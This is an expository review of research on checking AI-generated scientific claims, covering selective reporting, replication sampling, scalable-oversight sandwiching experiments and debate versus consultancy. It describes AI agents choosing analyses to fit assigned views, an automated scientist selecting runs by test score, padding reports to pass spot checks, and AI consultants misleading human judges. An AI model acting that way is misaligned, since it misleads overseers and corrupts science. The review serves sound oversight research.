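So far, each claim has had one attempt at passing. Researchers commonly use statistical tests with a 5% false-positive rate, meaning that 5% of analyses where no effect exists will still show one. If an AI system runs 20 independent analyses where no effect exists, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

Selection can make a good check nearly useless. Suppose the system in the example tries 20 independent versions of each claim and submits whichever one passes. Nearly all 100 true claims pass, but so do about 790 of the 900 false ones. Only 11% of the accepted claims are then true, barely above the base rate of 10%.

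A judge who knew about all 20 analyses could require a false-positive rate of 0.25% from each, which would bring the overall chance of a false success back to about 5%. This correction isn't possible when the judge sees only the best run, because the judge can't tell from that result how many analyses were tried.

*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) points out that the labour that once limited the number of papers also limited the number of analyses. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) show how weak that limit has become. They gave AI agents the same data and question but opposite starting opinions, for example on whether immigration weakens support for the welfare state. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models and reported one, which took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. The reported results leaned towards the assigned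 opinions, and still did so, though less strongly, after Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration data to remove any real relationship.

Reviewers could not have caught this from the reports. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of them, and in a sample of 40 read by human experts, most of the experts passed 31. The individual analyses were mostly defensible, and the bias came from which analyses the agents explored and which one they reported.

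Miao and colleagues propose measuring how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that someone might reasonably have run. AI agents generate thousands of these analyses for about $100 per question, and the *m-value* is roughly the share of them with a result at least as extreme. One human team had reported a negative effect of immigration 12 standard errors from zero, but its m-value was only 0.03. A low m-value suggests that the reported analysis was selected for its result, but doesn't show that the result is wrong. If most of the analyses share a mistake, a high m-value is weak evidence that the result is right.

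Selection can also happen without anyone asking for it. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined how two automated scientists chose which of five runs to take forward. They swapped the scores so that the run with the worst training results had the best result on the final test, which should play no part in the choice. One of the systems, The AI Scientist v2, picked that run in 49% of trials after the swap and in none before it.

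### What a clean sample certifies

A laboratory that can't check every claim may replicate a random sample. Suppose it replicates 30 claims from one AI system and all of them hold up. If a share q of the system's claims would fail, the chance of 30 successes is (1 − q)^30, which stays above 5% until q reaches 9.5%. The laboratory can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 10%. When no replication fails, three divided by the number of replications approximates this limit. Lowering the limit to 1% would take 299 replications without a failure. A single failure among the first 30 would raise it to about 15%.

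The limit applies only to claims of the kind sampled, made by the same version of the system. It also assumes that each replication correctly shows whether the claim is true. López-Nicolás (2026) found in *Evaluation of replication success* that, at typical sample sizes, one original study and one replication often provide too little information for a definite conclusion.

Sampling within a long document has a similar weakness. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, consider a reviewer who thinks a document is equally likely to be sound or to contain two false claims. If the reviewer checks five of its ten claims and finds no error, the chance that the document is sound rises from 50% to 82%. If the document has 80 claims, five clean checks raise it only to 53%, and the reviewer needs 40 to reach 80%. An AI system can thus make a flawed report more likely to pass a spot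 check by padding it with true statements.

### Claims optimised to convince the judge

These calculations treat sensitivity and specificity as fixed, but both come from measurements on a particular mix of claims. Training a system on the judge's scores changes that mix by rewarding convincing errors. Selecting the most persuasive outputs has a similar effect without training.

Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, trace the damage to the probability that a false claim looks convincing. Most true claims look convincing already, so optimisation mainly raises the pass rate of false ones. Suppose that in the example that rate rises from 10% to 80%, the same as for true claims. The check then accepts 80 true claims and 720 false ones, so 10% of the accepted claims are true, the same share as before the check. A second check that also passed true and false claims at equal rates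 would leave that share unchanged.

A weak check can become more informative if the judge answers a different question. Kamitani and Shirakawa discuss AI systems that use brain scans to reconstruct what a person was looking at. Suppose 95% of genuine reconstructions look realistic, but so do 90% of spurious ones, in which the AI has made up the detail. A realistic picture then multiplies the odds that the reconstruction is genuine by only 1.06. If the judge instead uses the reconstruction to pick the original image out of 100, the judge might pick correctly for 90% of genuine reconstructions and 1% of spurious ones, so a correct pick multiplies the odds by 90.

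Their remedy is to run the whole process on data where the effect is absent and count how often it produces a convincing claim. The shuffled immigration data were a control of this kind. This measurement goes out of date when the system changes, so the judge has to repeat it.

### Deciding what to check first

*The Verification Bottleneck* proposes combining prediction markets, statistical thresholds and anomaly detection to decide which AI-generated claims to verify first. Research on human-written studies gives some idea of how each might perform.

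In a prediction market on science, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if a study replicates, and the price estimates the probability that it will. According to *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, such markets correctly predicted 73% of about a hundred replications, compared with 66% for a simple survey. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) used market prices to choose which of 41 studies to replicate. Ten of the 12 highest-priced studies replicated, as did four of the 12 lowest-priced.

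The market is useful for ranking claims but weak for certifying them. If a place in the top 12 counts as acceptance, the market had a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 80%. At those rates, only 28% of the claims it accepted from the example's 1,000 would be true. Even 28% is generous, because the calculation leaves out the 17 studies with middling prices.

Markets also use up expert attention. Holzmeister and colleagues needed 162 social scientists to price 41 studies. They also had to replicate two randomly chosen middling studies, to give traders a reason to bet on studies that were otherwise unlikely to be tested. AI forecasters could do the trading, and *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites evidence that groups of language models match or approach human crowds. But the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*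 shows that automated forecasts vary widely in performance. Forecasters that resemble the system behind the claims may also share its blind spots.

Statistical thresholds take almost no effort to apply. *Predicting replicability* (2021) found that the p-values of original findings, which measure how surprising the data would be if there were no effect, were related to whether the findings replicated. But a false claim can easily pass a threshold if it is selected from many attempts. Even at a strict 0.5% false-positive rate, 20 independent attempts have nearly a 10% chance of producing at least one false positive.

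Anomaly detection can flag too many papers to help an editor choose which ones to check. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) ran an automated check on the data and code behind 4,452 economics articles, and it flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of them. An editor would still have to work out which discrepancies affect a conclusion.

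*The Verification Bottleneck* also proposes tiers, in which a claim's status depends on how deeply someone has verified it. If the first check in the example takes one hour per claim and the second takes 20, running both on every claim would take 21,000 hours. Running the second only on the 170 claims that pass the first would cut the total to 4,400 hours and accept the same 73 claims. Readers could see from a claim's status whether it belongs to the group that is 47% true or the one that is 88% true. However, the 20 true claims rejected at the first tier would never reach the better check. Sending a few random rejects to the second tier would show how many true claims the first is wrongly rejecting.

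### Making the producer pay

Triage rations the judge's time, but a journal could also require submitters to do more of the work. Ma, who has built a prototype, proposes that authors supply a "blueprint" with each paper, a diagram linking every claim to its evidence and assumptions, to save readers some of that work. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) suggests that journals begin with a light check that the main claims correspond to actual code, data or proofs.

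Luo and colleagues want journals to require the full logs and code of AI-run research. In their test, an AI auditor looking for selective reporting was right 53.5% of the time when given only the paper, which is close to guessing, and 70% of the time when also given the logs and code. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* adds that records should show who is responsible for the work, because a journal cannot question or sanction an AI agent as it can a human author.

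Paperwork alone may not deter anyone, since an AI system can write a blueprint as easily as a paper. Logs can also mislead, because a researcher could launch 20 separate projects and submit only the log of the one that worked. The judge could count the attempts if projects were entered in a public register before they started and journals refused unregistered work.

The requirement is harder to evade when the evidence is difficult to fake and easy for others to check. A mathematician can supply a Lean proof, and a company can have an outside laboratory test its protein designs, as Anthropic did. For laboratory claims, the producer then has to pay for the experiment, which costs as much as before, so a rule that a large AI company could easily meet might shut out a small university group.

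## Non-experts assisted by AI on expert-level questions

AI assistance could help a non-expert accept more true claims and reject more false ones. Researchers can measure this only with claims that the non-expert cannot judge alone and that the researchers already know to be true or false. Most experiments therefore use exam questions, which come with an answer key and are quick to score.

### Sandwiching

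The usual design for these experiments comes from *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021). Its main example was GPT-3, which had been trained on a great deal of writing about illness and could probably have given better health advice than strangers on Reddit. By default, though, it imitated a random internet user. Cotra asked how people with less medical knowledge than the model could get its best advice, and how they would know they had succeeded.

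Sandwiching uses a model that knows more about a task than one group of people but less than another. The experts first train the model with their own feedback, which shows how well it can do. The non-experts then try to train it to the same level without the experts. Cotra suggested, for example, that people who cannot code might train a model to write short programs. Non-experts might have an AI model explain technical terms, split the problem among many people, or ask the model to justify its answers in simpler language. Replying to readers of *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra agreed that the non-experts' training should use no data from the experts.

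The design needs non-experts who cannot answer the questions alone, because otherwise a good score would be no evidence that the AI had helped. It also needs experts who can answer them, so that someone can score the answers. The model has to know things that the non-experts don't, or they would gain nothing by asking it.

The hope is that a method that works when experts can check it will still work when no expert can. Cotra thought there was a good chance of this if the same method succeeded in several fields and with people at several skill levels. One reader was more doubtful, arguing that business owners have hired lawyers for centuries and still have no dependable way to get a contract as good as one an owner with legal training would produce.

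### Questions that only experts can answer

GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A") is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions, each with four options, and tried to make them impossible to answer by searching the web. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled non-experts got 34% right, although they had unrestricted web access and spent more than half an hour per question on average. It reports that other specialists, who held or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field, got 65%, or 74% leaving out mistakes they recognised in retrospect.

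Random guessing would score 25%. If people either know an answer or guess at random, the non-experts' score of 34% means they worked out only about 12% of the questions, which leaves plenty of room for AI help to make a difference. By the same calculation, the specialists knew only slightly more than half of the answers, so a single specialist would be a poor grader for the whole set.

Many researchers use GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset containing only questions that both expert validators answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Requiring both experts to reach the keyed answer independently removes many questions with a wrong answer key. It also limits the difficulty by excluding questions that either expert got wrong.

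Humanity's Last Exam is broader and harder. Nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions wrote it, competing for $500,000 in prizes (Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium, 2026, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*). The 2,500 public questions cover more than a hundred subjects, from hummingbird bones to the pronunciation of Biblical Hebrew. Each contributor supplied an answer and a detailed solution.

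*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) sent questions to human reviewers only if AI models had failed to answer them. More than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 such questions. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped the contributors improve their questions, and organisers and expert reviewers approved the final set. The paper prints the reviewers' instructions, which were to give a score of zero to questions that were too simple and that AI models could answer. The published scores cover only AI models, so there are no expert or non-expert scores to compare with GPQA's. Even an expert in one of the exam's subjects would be a non-expert in most of the others.

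### Wrong answer keys

Keeping the questions that AI models fail also tends to keep questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers one of these correctly is marked wrong and the question looks hard. A small error rate among submissions can therefore become a large one in the exam. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key and all of those passed this filter, they would make up 2,100 of the 13,000 questions sent to reviewers, or 16%.

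*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) found about that rate among the exam's physics questions. Of the 99 questions it audited closely, 16 had an official answer that was incorrect or made no physical sense. All 16 had passed review by at least one person with a graduate degree and received final approval. The audit covered only text questions that needed an exact answer and several steps of reasoning, so the rate may differ in the rest of the exam.

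Other questions had no single right answer. One, on metal fatigue, required assuming a maximum number of load cycles. The answer key used 10 million, but 1 million is an equally standard choice, so a model that used it would lose the mark even if its reasoning was sound. Yeadon and colleagues dropped 11 questions in all for this and similar faults.

Experts also find it harder to judge an argument than its conclusion. In a pilot, six annotators independently read 18 AI-written solutions to the physics questions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct, 86% on whether the solution contained an error, and only 43% on which step first went wrong. In the main study, 154 of 237 AI-written solutions reached the correct answer, but 24 of those contained a mistake in the reasoning that checking only the final answer would miss.

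A wrong answer key can do more harm than no key. Yeadon and colleagues gave seven AI models a set of solutions with wrong conclusions and asked them to look for errors. When told that the wrong conclusion was correct, the models flagged errors 66 percentage points less often than when given the true answer, and 39 points less often than when given no answer. People who grade with a faulty key may well make the same mistake, though the experiment tested only AI models.

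### Bowman's experiment in 2022

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reported the first test of sandwiching, which was small but had an encouraging result. The test used two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU consists largely of practice questions for exams, from high school to professional level. QuALITY tests understanding of short stories of about 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per QuALITY question, which was too little time to read the story, so anyone could serve as the non-expert.

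Five people worked on each set. They answered 100 questions while chatting with a language model however they liked, then another 100 without it. The model had 52 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and was far weaker than today's. Bowman and colleagues left out one person from each group who did much better alone than the others, scoring 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY. Those two already had the knowledge or skills the model was supposed to help with.

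| | MMLU | QuALITY, five-minute limit |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Vote among people with the model | 78% | 86% |
| Experts or untimed readers (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the model beat both the model alone and people alone. Some participants said they asked about each answer option separately and restarted the chat in between, so that the model could not simply repeat itself. On QuALITY, participants reported asking for quotations and looking them up in the story.

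The experiment was easier than real oversight in several ways. An answer key replaced the experts, and nobody tried to train the model. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning worked. An overseer facing a new scientific claim gets no such feedback. Bowman and colleagues concluded that the result did not justify relying on plain conversation to oversee more capable systems.

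The participants were also overconfident. With the model's help, their average confidence on MMLU rose from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy was 75%. When their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Some participants accepted plausible-sounding false statements from the model because they knew too little to check them.

### Chatting with a model that is right 75% of the time

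In Bowman's experiment, people alone scored as well on MMLU as the model did when asked directly, so they had plenty of knowledge to contribute. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when people have very little. They recruited 192 people online and gave each four two-choice questions, covering contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language that almost nobody speaks. For each participant, the model's direct answer was right on exactly three of the four.

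Participants first gave their own answer and their confidence in it. They then chatted with GPT-3.5 and answered again, spending about seven minutes per question. Their instructions included questioning techniques from Bowman's experiment and a note that the assistant was usually right but not always. Nobody could use the web. Half the participants also read two AI-written arguments before the chat, one for each answer, because earlier research had found that considering the opposite view reduces bias.

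The participants scored 55% alone, barely better than guessing, and 71% after the chat. Accepting the model's direct answer every time would have given them 75%.

The group that saw no arguments scored 69%, significantly below the model's 75%. The group that saw arguments for both answers scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score. The planned tests found no overall benefit from showing the arguments. Telling some participants about a possible £6 bonus for good questioning made no measurable difference either.

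The arguments may have helped when the model's direct answer was wrong, which is when oversight matters most. In those cases, people who had read both arguments chose the right answer more often than people who had not. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance, so it needs further testing. Other experiments provide this by having people judge longer debates between AI systems.

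Participants reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's direct answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the chat model happened to support the right answer this time, and in four the participant seems to have entered the opposite of the intended answer by mistake. But in 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from its replies. Oversight requires this kind of skill, but it depends on the model making visible mistakes. A model that was wrong but consistent would give the judge much less evidence of the error.

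### Twenty minutes of online research

For the main experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in Britain who had done well on a short version of the task, and gave them more time, better pay and access to the web. Over several weeks, each worked through 48 questions on the law, surgery and Lojban, for $17.50 a question. They gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, gave a second estimate, researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. They could not use AI systems for the research. GPT-4 answered 36 of the 48 questions correctly, and participants again knew only that it was right most of the time.

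Half of the participants also received six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up to check its answer. The suggestions made no difference overall. Participants who received them scored 73%, and those who didn't scored 74%.

Experts judged that only 39% of the suggestions for the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong would probably lead a non-expert towards the right answer, and 55% of those GPT-4 had labelled high priority. In the first wave of 67 participants, the group with suggestions did slightly worse than the group without. The difference disappeared in the second wave, when Recchia and colleagues added a $15 bonus for each correct answer and let people stop early if they were sure.

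Researching GPT-4's answers made both groups more confident in them, including the wrong ones. Their confidence rose more when the answer was right, so the research did give them useful information. But someone who weighed the evidence correctly would, on average, have become less confident in the wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and overweight evidence for what one already believes. GPT-4's explanations usually contained many true statements, and people may have counted each one they confirmed as support for the conclusion.

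The participants' own accounts fit this explanation. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the work, quotes several people who became more confident in a wrong answer. One found nothing that specifically disputed the AI's answer and concluded it must be right. Another did not understand the legal question well enough to decide and had "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

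Failing to find a problem with a claim is weak evidence for it when the searcher might not recognise one. A chemist who finds no error in a spectrum learns much more about the claim than a non-expert who finds none, because the chemist would probably have noticed an error. The size of the effect in this experiment is uncertain because everyone saw the same 12 wrong answers, which may have been unusually difficult to disprove online.

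Ten other people researched the same questions without AI help and also averaged 73%, but their scores varied far more than those of the 106 who had seen GPT-4's answers. The two best scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106, and the weakest scored 50%. Someone who accepted every answer from GPT-4 would have scored 75%, and most of the 106 scored close to that. Seeing the AI's answer first may have moved both careful and careless researchers towards the model's score, but ten people are too few to prove it.

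Recchia and colleagues also tried to teach a model to research like the two best people. They trained GPT-4o on records of 72 searches by those two people and had it write similar records for new questions. Reading these imagined records did not make GPT-4o's answers more accurate.

### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Given these null results, it is unclear why people did so well in Bowman's experiment. Recchia and colleagues obtained the original transcripts and counted the messages people sent to the model. On MMLU, people sent an average of 4.5 messages for questions they got right and 5.6 for questions they got wrong. Accuracy was highest when they sent none. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern, with averages of 3.6 and 5.8.

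Longer conversations were not associated with better answers, which may mean that careful questioning did not produce the gains. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people often just answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and accepted the model's answer if they didn't. The transcripts cannot prove this, because people probably talk longer about harder questions, which would produce the same pattern even if the talking helped.

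By a rough calculation, the simple strategy would have been enough to reach the 75% that people scored in the experiment. If each person either knew an answer or guessed among the four options, a score of 57% without the model means that they knew about 43% of the answers. If they then accepted the model's answer on the other 57% of questions, and it was right on 57% of those, they would score 43% + (57% × 57%), or about 76%.

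The same calculation for QuALITY gives 72%, below the 77% that people achieved. The QuALITY transcripts also showed no link between accuracy and the number of messages. People could find the model's quotations in the story within seconds, which is much easier than checking a claim about surgery, so some of the gain on QuALITY may have come from real checking.

The gain from the simple strategy shrinks as models improve. If a person knows a share *k* of the answers and the model gets a share *m* of all questions right, the strategy beats full deference by *k*(1 − *m*). The gain was about 18 percentage points in Bowman's MMLU experiment. It could have been at most 2.5 points in Recchia's first experiment, where people knew about 10% of the answers and the model was right 75% of the time. It would be 0.6 points for the non-experts who worked out the answers to 12% of GPQA questions, if they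 were paired with a model that is right 95% of the time.

Judging the model's answers critically also becomes less rewarding as the model gets more accurate. On a question with two options, a judge gains a point by overruling a wrong answer and loses one by overruling a right answer, compared with always accepting the model's answer. A model that is right 75% of the time gives three right answers for every wrong one, so the judge comes out ahead only if they are more than three times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. At 95% accuracy, they must be more than 19 times as likely.

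People in Recchia's first experiment overruled 38% of the model's wrong answers. Their total score implies that they also overruled about 18% of its right ones. They were about twice as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one, but they needed to be three times as likely.

Overall accuracy understates what these judges contributed. About 80% of the model's answers that they accepted were right, compared with 75% of all its answers. Even this modest filter might be useful to a laboratory that loses far more by acting on a false claim than by dropping a true one. If the judges always deferred to the model, they would reject no false claims, and the laboratory could save money by not using them.

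Other research on people working with AI is consistent with this. Recchia and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which found that people and AI together did worse on average than whichever was better alone. Together they tended to do better than either alone only where the people were already more accurate than the AI. The experiments dated from 2020 to 2023, and those from 2022 and 2023 showed no clear effect in either direction.

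Many experiments test an oversight method by comparing it with consultancy, in which one AI system argues to the judge for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. A judge who always defers then scores only 50%, which is easy to beat. Recchia and colleagues recommend comparing with open consultancy instead, in which the system argues for the answer it chose, so a judge who always defers scores as well as the system. They knew of no published test in which human judges overseeing a modern frontier model did better with another method than with open consultancy.

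### When the model outscores the experts

Leading models no longer score between non-experts and experts on the older question sets. They now score more than 90% on MMLU, above the 90% that Bowman and colleagues used as an estimate for experts. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4 scored 39% when the set came out. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) lists 26 models above 90% as of September 2026, with Gemini 3.1 Pro first at 95.45%. Vals AI, which tests and ranks models, has stopped running the test on new ones. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA clearly saturated, meaning scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish between models.

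Humanity's Last Exam has stayed difficult for only slightly longer. GPT-4o scored 2.7% on it, and GPT-5 scored 25.3%. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still puts frontier models at about 20 to 40%. That range already looks out of date for some subjects. Yeadon and colleagues tested three models on the physics questions, and the models were right 65% of the time. The team had removed faulty questions and corrected the answer key, so this figure is not directly comparable with scores on the whole exam.

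Once a model outscores the experts, they can no longer grade it by their own opinions. Suppose a model answers four-option questions correctly 95% of the time and an expert 74%, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the expert is right only about one time in eight. An experimenter who treated the expert's answers as the truth would mark the model wrong whenever it was right in these disputes, and would also mark down a non-expert who rightly sided with it.

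An answer key can still work, because a question's author may know the answer from a source other experts lack, such as unpublished research. But the key has to be more accurate than the model. If 16% of a key's answers are wrong, a team that answered every question correctly would score 84%. As models improve, a growing share of their apparent errors will be errors in the key, and experimenters will need experts to tell the model's errors from the key's.

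Pooling experts' answers helps for a while after an AI model overtakes the typical expert. In *ChemExplain* (2026), eight chemists answered the same 600 questions, drawn from published papers they had not seen. They averaged 73.3%, or about 160 errors each, slightly worse than the AI model GPT-5.4, which made 140. But at least five of the eight chose the keyed answer on 94% of the questions, including 125 of the 140 that GPT-5.4 got wrong.

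If the chemists had made errors independently at their average rate, they would have reached that level of agreement on only about 86% of the questions. They must therefore have tended to miss different questions, probably because they work in different branches of chemistry. One of them scored 94.1% in his own branch. In contrast, the AI juries mentioned earlier had members who shared most of their mistakes. Reliable grading can also require a lot of expertise, since eight chemists had to answer each question here.

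Experimenters can also create the ground truth themselves. *DeepFact* (2026) describes a test of PhD-level specialists checking AI-written research reports. The experimenters took real sentences from the reports, introduced errors such as a misattributed citation, and hid the altered sentences among the claims to check. The experimenters only had to confirm that each change made the sentence wrong, which takes less knowledge than judging an open claim. However, planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than a model's real mistakes, and the method cannot show whether a new scientific claim is true.

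Researchers can also restore the gap by weakening the judge, as Bowman's time limit did, or by using a weaker AI model as the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* uses a weaker model and keeps only the questions on which two stronger models disagree, so the judge cannot defer without choosing between them.

Cotra anticipated models that are better than every expert and suggested giving AI assistance to both the non-experts and the experts in a sandwiching experiment. If a method removes the need for expertise, assisted non-experts should reach the same result as assisted experts. Agreement would be encouraging, but two groups relying on the same assistant could make the same mistakes.

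Cotra also suggested using hindsight. AI-assisted hedge fund analysts could help train a model to predict share prices, and researchers could compare it with one trained on which shares actually rose over a year. A laboratory could do something similar by asking non-experts to judge an AI system's predictions before running the experiments that test them. The results would provide a ground truth independent of expert opinion, but each question would cost as much as an experiment, whereas marking a multiple-choice exam costs almost nothing.

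## Debate judged by non-expert people

A person who questions a single model has to find its mistakes unaided. Debate adds a second system that knows the subject and wins by exposing those mistakes. Irving and colleagues left the question of whether this helps human judges to experiments, and the first attempts were discouraging. Carro and colleagues recount that when other researchers tried reading-comprehension debates of one or two turns in 2022, the debates did not make people more accurate.

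### Debates about a hidden story

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported the first positive result on a realistic task. It used hard questions about science-fiction stories from QuALITY, the reading test that Bowman's team had used, each with one right and one wrong answer. Two debaters read the story. The judge did not, and had to choose an answer using only the debaters' arguments and short quotations that the software marked as genuine. The debaters were people, mostly from New York University's debate team, standing in for future AI systems that argue well.

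Judges picked the right answer in 84% of 154 debates. In 96 consultancies with human consultants, they were right 74% of the time (p = 0.04). The best possible score was probably about 92.5%, because some questions had doubtful answer keys. Debates averaged 2.7 rounds, compared with 4 for consultancies, and revealed only 3.5% of the story on average.

The judges' mistakes suggest that an opponent helps by bringing out evidence. In about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. In a debate, the opponent can quote that evidence. Debates tended to fail for different reasons. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence, and in a third, the judge stopped too early for the debaters to answer the judge's final reasoning.

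When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges were right 78% of the time in debates and 80% in consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% when it argued for the right one, perhaps because its weak arguments for wrong answers were a strong clue that those answers were wrong. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time.

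In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) improved AI debaters' arguments by generating 16 versions for each turn and keeping the one that another model rated most persuasive. Human judges then chose the correct answer 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers.

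Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the systems were, this time with AI models as judges. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. If this holds generally, debate should work better as AI systems improve, and relying on a single adviser should become more dangerous.

### Why a hidden text is a poor stand-in for expertise

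The debaters in these experiments knew more than the judge only because they had read the story. Anyone could have caught up in an hour, and a judge who saw the decisive sentence would understand it at once. But if a chemist quotes a line of spectrum data to a non-expert, the non-expert can't tell what it shows without further explanation.

The quotations also gave judges evidence they could trust, as does the single fact that the judge checks at the end of the 1,024-fact debate. Judges of a scientific dispute may not have such evidence.

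Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their result may not extend to larger gaps in knowledge or to differences in reasoning skill. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) likewise argues that advanced AI systems will probably exceed people in many abilities, so an experiment that only hides information cannot fully test debate. The scores of 84% and 88% are good evidence that debate brings out relevant information, but they provide little evidence about whether a judge could follow information that takes training to understand.

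### Non-programmers judging code

*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes a New York University group's attempt to create a real gap in understanding by using judges who had never programmed. The judges saw a short program, an input and two possible outputs, and had to say which output was correct. They could use a search engine, and either two AI debaters or one consultant argued with them. The group ran two pilots, each with five judges who together decided ten debates and ten consultancies.

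Judges were correct in 80% of debates in both pilots, compared with 100% of consultancies in the first and 90% in the second. Each condition had only ten judgements, so these differences mean little. In the first pilot, both errors in debates involved the same program, which appeared to convert a number to another base but subtracted the base where a real conversion would divide by it.

The group abandoned the project because consultancy had worked too well. The experiment was meant to test whether debate protects people from an AI system that can deceive them, but these systems could not deceive anyone. In the first pilot, GPT-4 Turbo defended a wrong answer about a program that counts sentences beginning with "I" by appealing to the program's "abstract" and "metaphorical" meaning. In the second pilot, the group switched to harder programs and to Claude 3 Opus, which refused to help if the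 instructions hinted at misleading the judge. One consultant said that 14 is less than 5. On the harder programs, the systems arguing for the correct output also made many mistakes.

Judges therefore won by spotting contradictions and evasions, which takes no knowledge of programming. They rarely used the search engine, and some who did searched for a variable's name, which has no meaning outside the program. A more skilful liar could have invented consistent but false rules for the programming language, and a judge would have needed a well-chosen search to discover that they were false.

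### Judges who already have an opinion

People often have opinions about a scientific claim before they judge it, unlike readers of an unfamiliar story. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics as judges for *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They assessed claims that experts had checked against journal articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. The judges gave a verdict before and after three rounds with GPT-4o, which acted as either two debaters or one consultant and had relevant sources to cite.

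Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. Most of the difference came from mainstream judges, whose accuracy rose from 64% to 71% with debate and fell from 63% to 56% with consultancy. Sceptics improved under both protocols, and debate's 4.7-point lead among them could easily be chance (p = 0.2).

Debate helped mainly by keeping people from abandoning correct views. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23% of consultancies, compared with 9% of debates. When a consultant argued against a mainstream judge's initially correct answer, the judge kept it only 40% of the time.

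Consultancy also left judges badly overconfident. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.335 after consultancies, which is worse than that baseline, and 0.231 after debates, which is only slightly better.

The experiment is a weaker test of the effect of prior beliefs than its design suggests, because sceptics began almost as accurate as mainstream judges, at about 61% compared with 64%. A person's general outlook on the pandemic therefore had little bearing on whether they were right about a particular claim.

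### Little-known science and technology

Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements on ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, including mirror-image molecules, exascale computers, lab-grown embryo models and supersonic aircraft. They chose subjects on which a wrong general belief would mislead people. For example, the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, but someone who believes that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will tend to think that the country funded research into such flights and then gave up.

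Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, each of which had three turns of up to 100 words. The experiments produced 507 usable judgements, each from a different person. Participants first said which statement they believed and how confident they were, then read a debate or questioned a consultant, then answered again. They were told not to look anything up.

Among the 92 people in the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Nineteen people switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and four switched the other way. Among the 80 people in the consultancy condition, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Unlike the systems in the code pilots, the consultant was evidently persuasive enough to mislead people.

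Debate helped, but 57.6% is a low score on a choice between two statements. Guessing would score 50% on average, and coin tosses would do at least as well as these 92 people about 9% of the time. Even if the judges' true accuracy is 57.6%, a verdict removes less than 2% of the uncertainty in an even two-way choice, measured in bits. In the earlier batch of 1,000 claims, of which 10% are true, a judge with this accuracy would accept about 58 true claims and 382 false ones, so only 13% of the accepted claims would be true.

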